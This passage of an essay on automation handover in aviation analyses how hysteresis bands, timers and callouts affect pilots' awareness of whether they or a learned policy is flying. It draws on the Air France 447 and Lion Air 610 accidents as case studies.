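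In general, if turns are equally long and the pilot misses a fraction m of the handovers, the pilot is wrong for a fraction

m / (1 + m)

of the time. The handover rate doesn't appear in this formula. For chatter to increase the total time in confusion, something else has to be true.

Pilots may miss a larger share of handovers when they come in quick succession. If the share rises from 5% to 50%, the pilot is wrong a third of the time. Sarter and Woods report that problems with mode awareness are concentrated where transitions are frequent or the modes are complex, but they give no rates and didn't vary how often the modes changed. Woods and Sarter add that the work of managing automation tends to peak when the crew is already busiest, which makes a rising miss rate plausible.

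A pilot can also be confused without missing any handovers, because noticing takes time. If a pilot notices every handover one second late, the minimum delay in the FAA's test conventions, the pilot is wrong about who has control for four seconds out of 120 with the slow gate and 60 with the fast gate. If handovers came less than a second apart, the gate would have reversed each one before the pilot reacted to it.

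This delay is the stronger reason to expect chatter to cause confusion, since it doesn't depend on how attentive the pilot is. A slow gate, which rarely hands over, produces less confusion overall, but each missed handover can do more damage because the confusion can last longer. If the pilot has control without knowing it and the aircraft sinks at 0.4 metres a second, it loses 0.8 metres in two seconds but 12 metres in 30.

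### One score, two possible controllers

As in the earlier example of light fog, who has control inside a hysteresis band depends on which threshold the score reached last, and pilots cannot tell that from the present situation.

Consider two approaches with the gate's thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6.

| Height | Score, first approach | In control | Score, second approach | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
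| 1,000 feet | 0.35 | Policy | 0.65 | Pilot |
| 800 feet | 0.45 | Policy | 0.58 | Pilot |
| 600 feet | 0.55 | Policy | 0.55 | Pilot |

At 600 feet, the score is 0.55 on both approaches, and the weather, speed and position could be identical too, but the policy is flying the first and the pilot is flying the second. With a single threshold at 0.5, the pilot would have control in both cases, and anyone who could see the score would know who was flying.

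Rushby's test would catch this. Suppose the pilot's mental model is "I have control when conditions are bad", with the boundary at 0.5. The score rises to 0.65 and the pilot gets control, as the model predicts. The score then falls to 0.45. According to the model, the policy is now flying, but the gate has left control with the pilot. Two events are enough to produce the worst kind of confusion, in which neither the pilot nor the policy is flying.

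We can also calculate how often such a pilot would be wrong. Take the score used earlier to work out how much time a band buys, which fluctuates around its average with an exponentially fading correlation. The thresholds are again h standard deviations above and below the average. This kind of noise has the same statistics when played backwards, so the chance that the score last touched the upper threshold equals the chance that it will reach the upper threshold first from where it is now. For a score z inside the band, the pilot therefore has control with probability

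½ × (1 + S(z)/S(h))

where S(x) is the integral of e^(u²/2) from 0 to x. If the thresholds are one standard deviation from the average and the score is half a standard deviation above it, the probability is 72%. A pilot who assumed "the score is above average, so I have control" would be wrong more than a quarter of the time at that score.

The table averages this over all scores, including those outside the band, where the pilot's guess is always right.

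| h | Mean time between handovers | Time the score spends inside the band | Time the pilot's guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 s | 38% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.8 s | 68% | 20% |
| 2 | 11 s | 95% | 38% |
| 3 | 84 s | 99.7% | 48% |

As the hysteresis band gets wider, handovers become rarer, but the pilot can infer less from the score about who has control. With the widest band, a pilot relying on the score would be right little more than half the time.

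This is a real drawback, but there are two reasons to keep the band. First, pilots rarely infer who is flying from conditions alone. They remember whether they were flying a moment ago, and a band makes that memory more useful because control usually stays where it was. Second, removing the band helps only a pilot who can see the score. A learned policy may be uncertain for reasons a pilot can't recognize from the cockpit, such as an unfamiliar pattern of shadows on the runway, so a pilot looking at the same runway couldn't predict what a single-threshold gate would do either.

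Pilots need a more complex mental model for timers than for bands. With a band, the pilot needs to remember only the last handover to know who has control. If the gate also has a dwell time, the pilot has to know whether the minimum time has run out to predict what the gate will do next. If it has a lockout that doubles after each override, the pilot has to know how many overrides there have been. Rushby suggests judging a design by the simplest mental model that can track its behavior. By that standard, adding every remedy at once could produce a gate that never chatters but that nobody can predict.

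Even ordinary autopilots may need some hysteresis. Leveson and Palmer proposed the repair in which Rushby's program found a flaw, and they warned that a version of it might need hysteresis to stop "ping-ponging" between modes.

### Displays and callouts

When a pilot can't tell from the score who is flying, the cockpit can show it. Rushby tests this idea by adding a pilot to his model who may misremember at any moment whether altitude capture is armed. The program then finds many mismatches. He next adds a light that comes on when capture is armed, and has the pilot check it and update their belief before every action. With this change, no action surprises the pilot, however often they forget.

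A light showing who has control would work the same way for a gate, but Rushby's result covers only pilots who are about to act. A pilot who wrongly believes the policy is flying has no reason to touch the controls, and so no reason to look at the light. The glideslope failure in the 737 trainer suggests that even looking at the right display isn't always enough. A handover to the pilot therefore needs a signal that doesn't depend on where the pilot is looking.

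Sarter and Woods suggest signalling mode changes through sound or touch, because a pilot's eyes are often busy. The signal should also identify whether the pilot or the autopilot now has control. If every handover produces the same chime, a pilot who keeps track by counting chimes and misses one will be wrong about who has control until they miss another. If the signal is instead a spoken "you have control" or "autopilot has control", the next callout corrects the mistake.

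But callouts can't fix chatter. In the example landing with five possible rules, the gate that decided at every step made 45 handovers in three minutes. At 1.5 seconds each, the callouts would take 68 seconds. Some of the policy's turns lasted only a fifth of a second, so the pilot would have control back before hearing that they had lost it. A hysteresis band or a phase-level decision first has to make handovers rare enough to announce. The callout then removes most of the band's disadvantage, because the pilot no longer has to infer anything from the score.

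A good display could also help the pilot anticipate the next handover. Sarter and Woods propose displays that trace what the automation has done and what it is likely to do under the current settings. For a gate, this could be a bar showing the score between its two thresholds, with the threshold that would trigger the next handover highlighted. If the pilot is flying and the score is dropping towards 0.4, they can see that the policy is about to take over. The pilot would have to watch another instrument, so the display is better suited to planning the next minute than to announcing a handover.

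A stricter option is to require the pilot's consent. If the gate can only prompt the pilot to return control, and the policy takes over when the pilot presses a button, the pilot can hardly miss the change. Sarter and Woods consider a version in which everyone, human or machine, must agree to every input, and object that it would defeat the purpose of sharing the work. The objection is much weaker if consent is needed only to return control to the policy and this happens a few times per flight. Waiting for consent before handing control to the pilot could be dangerous if the policy is already failing.

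The reasoning here is stronger than the evidence. Rushby represented the pilot's forgetting as a line of code, and the A320 study found that the automation still surprised pilots in one of the most advanced cockpits of its time. EMICS, which switches control between search robots and their operators, announced every switch, but operators still fought it for control. They knew which mode they were in and disagreed with it, so a better announcement would not have helped.

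### Air France flight 447

In this accident, described earlier as a case of a pilot acting before understanding, the automation also came and went. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012. The table gives times from the moment the autopilot disconnected, at 2:10:05.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The stall warning soon sounds briefly, twice. |
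| 11 s | Second pilot says they have lost the speed readings. |
| 46 s | Stall warning begins to sound continuously. |
| 1 min 32 s | Second pilot takes control, and the first takes it back almost at once. |
| About 1 min 40 s | Stall warning stops after 54 seconds. |
| About 2 min 12 s | First pilot pushes the nose down. The stall warning soon returns. |
| 4 min 23 s | Recordings end. |

The autopilot disconnected once and would have come back only if the crew had pressed a button, so it didn't chatter. But the flight director's guidance bars disappeared when the speed readings became unreliable and came back whenever the data passed the computers' checks. This happened several times, without any action by the crew.

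BEA concluded that this difference probably played a role in the accident. Because the bars vanish when the data are bad, they seem trustworthy when they return. They were green and in the centre of the main display, and may have influenced how the pilot responded to the stall warning. The mode they were following could also have changed while they were gone, and the only way to find out was to read a separate mode display, which BEA thought was probably difficult under such a workload. BEA questioned whether the bars should reappear automatically.

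The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed dropped below 60 knots, even though the aircraft was deeply stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the speed readings became valid and the warning came back. The crew could therefore have taken the warning to mean that they had just made things worse.

The captain returned to the cockpit at about the time the stall warning first stopped. BEA found that the warning's repeated stopping and starting may have made the situation much harder for him to analyse, although by then it was almost certainly too late to recover. Flying's *The Final Chapter*, a report on the investigation, notes that BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds.

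The warning would have been less confusing if it had latched on until reliable data showed normal flight, because it would then have sounded throughout the stall. Such a warning depends on past readings as well as current ones. This hidden state makes a hysteresis band hard to read, but it would have helped here because the aircraft was still stalled even when the sensors could no longer confirm it.

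The two pilots also exchanged control without a clear handover. The second pilot said "controls to the left" and took priority over the first pilot's stick, and the first pilot took priority back without announcing it. About two minutes later, both were moving their sticks at once. Spoken callouts are supposed to prevent this, but the pilots failed to use them properly under stress, even though they were sitting side by side.

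None of this tests a learned gate. On flight 447, advice and warnings switched repeatedly while the pilots kept control of the aircraft. The computers switched because sensors had failed, not because they estimated whether a machine or a person would fly better. The accident does support the narrower point that guidance which disappears and returns by itself can mislead a crew even if they never lose control to a machine.

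### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The aircraft had an automatic system called MCAS that moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the wing seemed close to a stall.

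Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS relied on a single, faulty angle-of-attack sensor and that Boeing had not told pilots about the system, according to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). When the crew trimmed the nose back up, MCAS paused and then pushed it down again, because the false reading hadn't changed.

This was a conflict over control rather than chatter, because the false reading stayed on one side of the threshold. A hysteresis band would have made no difference, and a longer pause would only have spaced out the opposing inputs. The system needed a rule that treated the pilots' repeated corrections as evidence of a system error, or a second sensor to check the first.

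All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions for a surprise were present. MCAS acted without an instruction, the pilots' understanding of the aircraft didn't include it, and they could see its effects but had no indication of the cause. In Rushby's terms, their mental model had no state for "MCAS is active", so they couldn't predict the next push. Watching the mode display more closely wouldn't have helped, because they didn't know the mode existed.

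The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that investigators listed design errors and a lack of information about handling such failures among the causes. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, citing The Seattle Times's account of the report, says Boeing had reasoned that a pilot could counter MCAS just by pulling back on the control column, but events and later tests showed that the crew also needed to use cut-out switches. Both the accident crew and the crew of the previous flight took about eight seconds to respond, twice the four seconds that FAA conventions allow before recovery begins in a climb. In a simulator test, the column became too heavy to move after only two MCAS activations that the pilot had not countered.

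Eight seconds is a long time for a gate to wait for a response, but a designer who assumes people will respond faster could repeat Boeing's mistake. MCAS differed from the gates discussed here because it followed a fixed rule, affected only the trim, and never handed over control. Its immediate problem was false data, as on Qantas Flight 72, whereas a learned gate may misclassify a situation even when all its data are correct.

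Accident records also can't show how often a system confuses its operators. The same aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely. To find out whether a learned gate causes mode confusion, researchers would have to vary how often it hands over, ask pilots at unannounced moments who has control, and count both the correct and the wrong answers.
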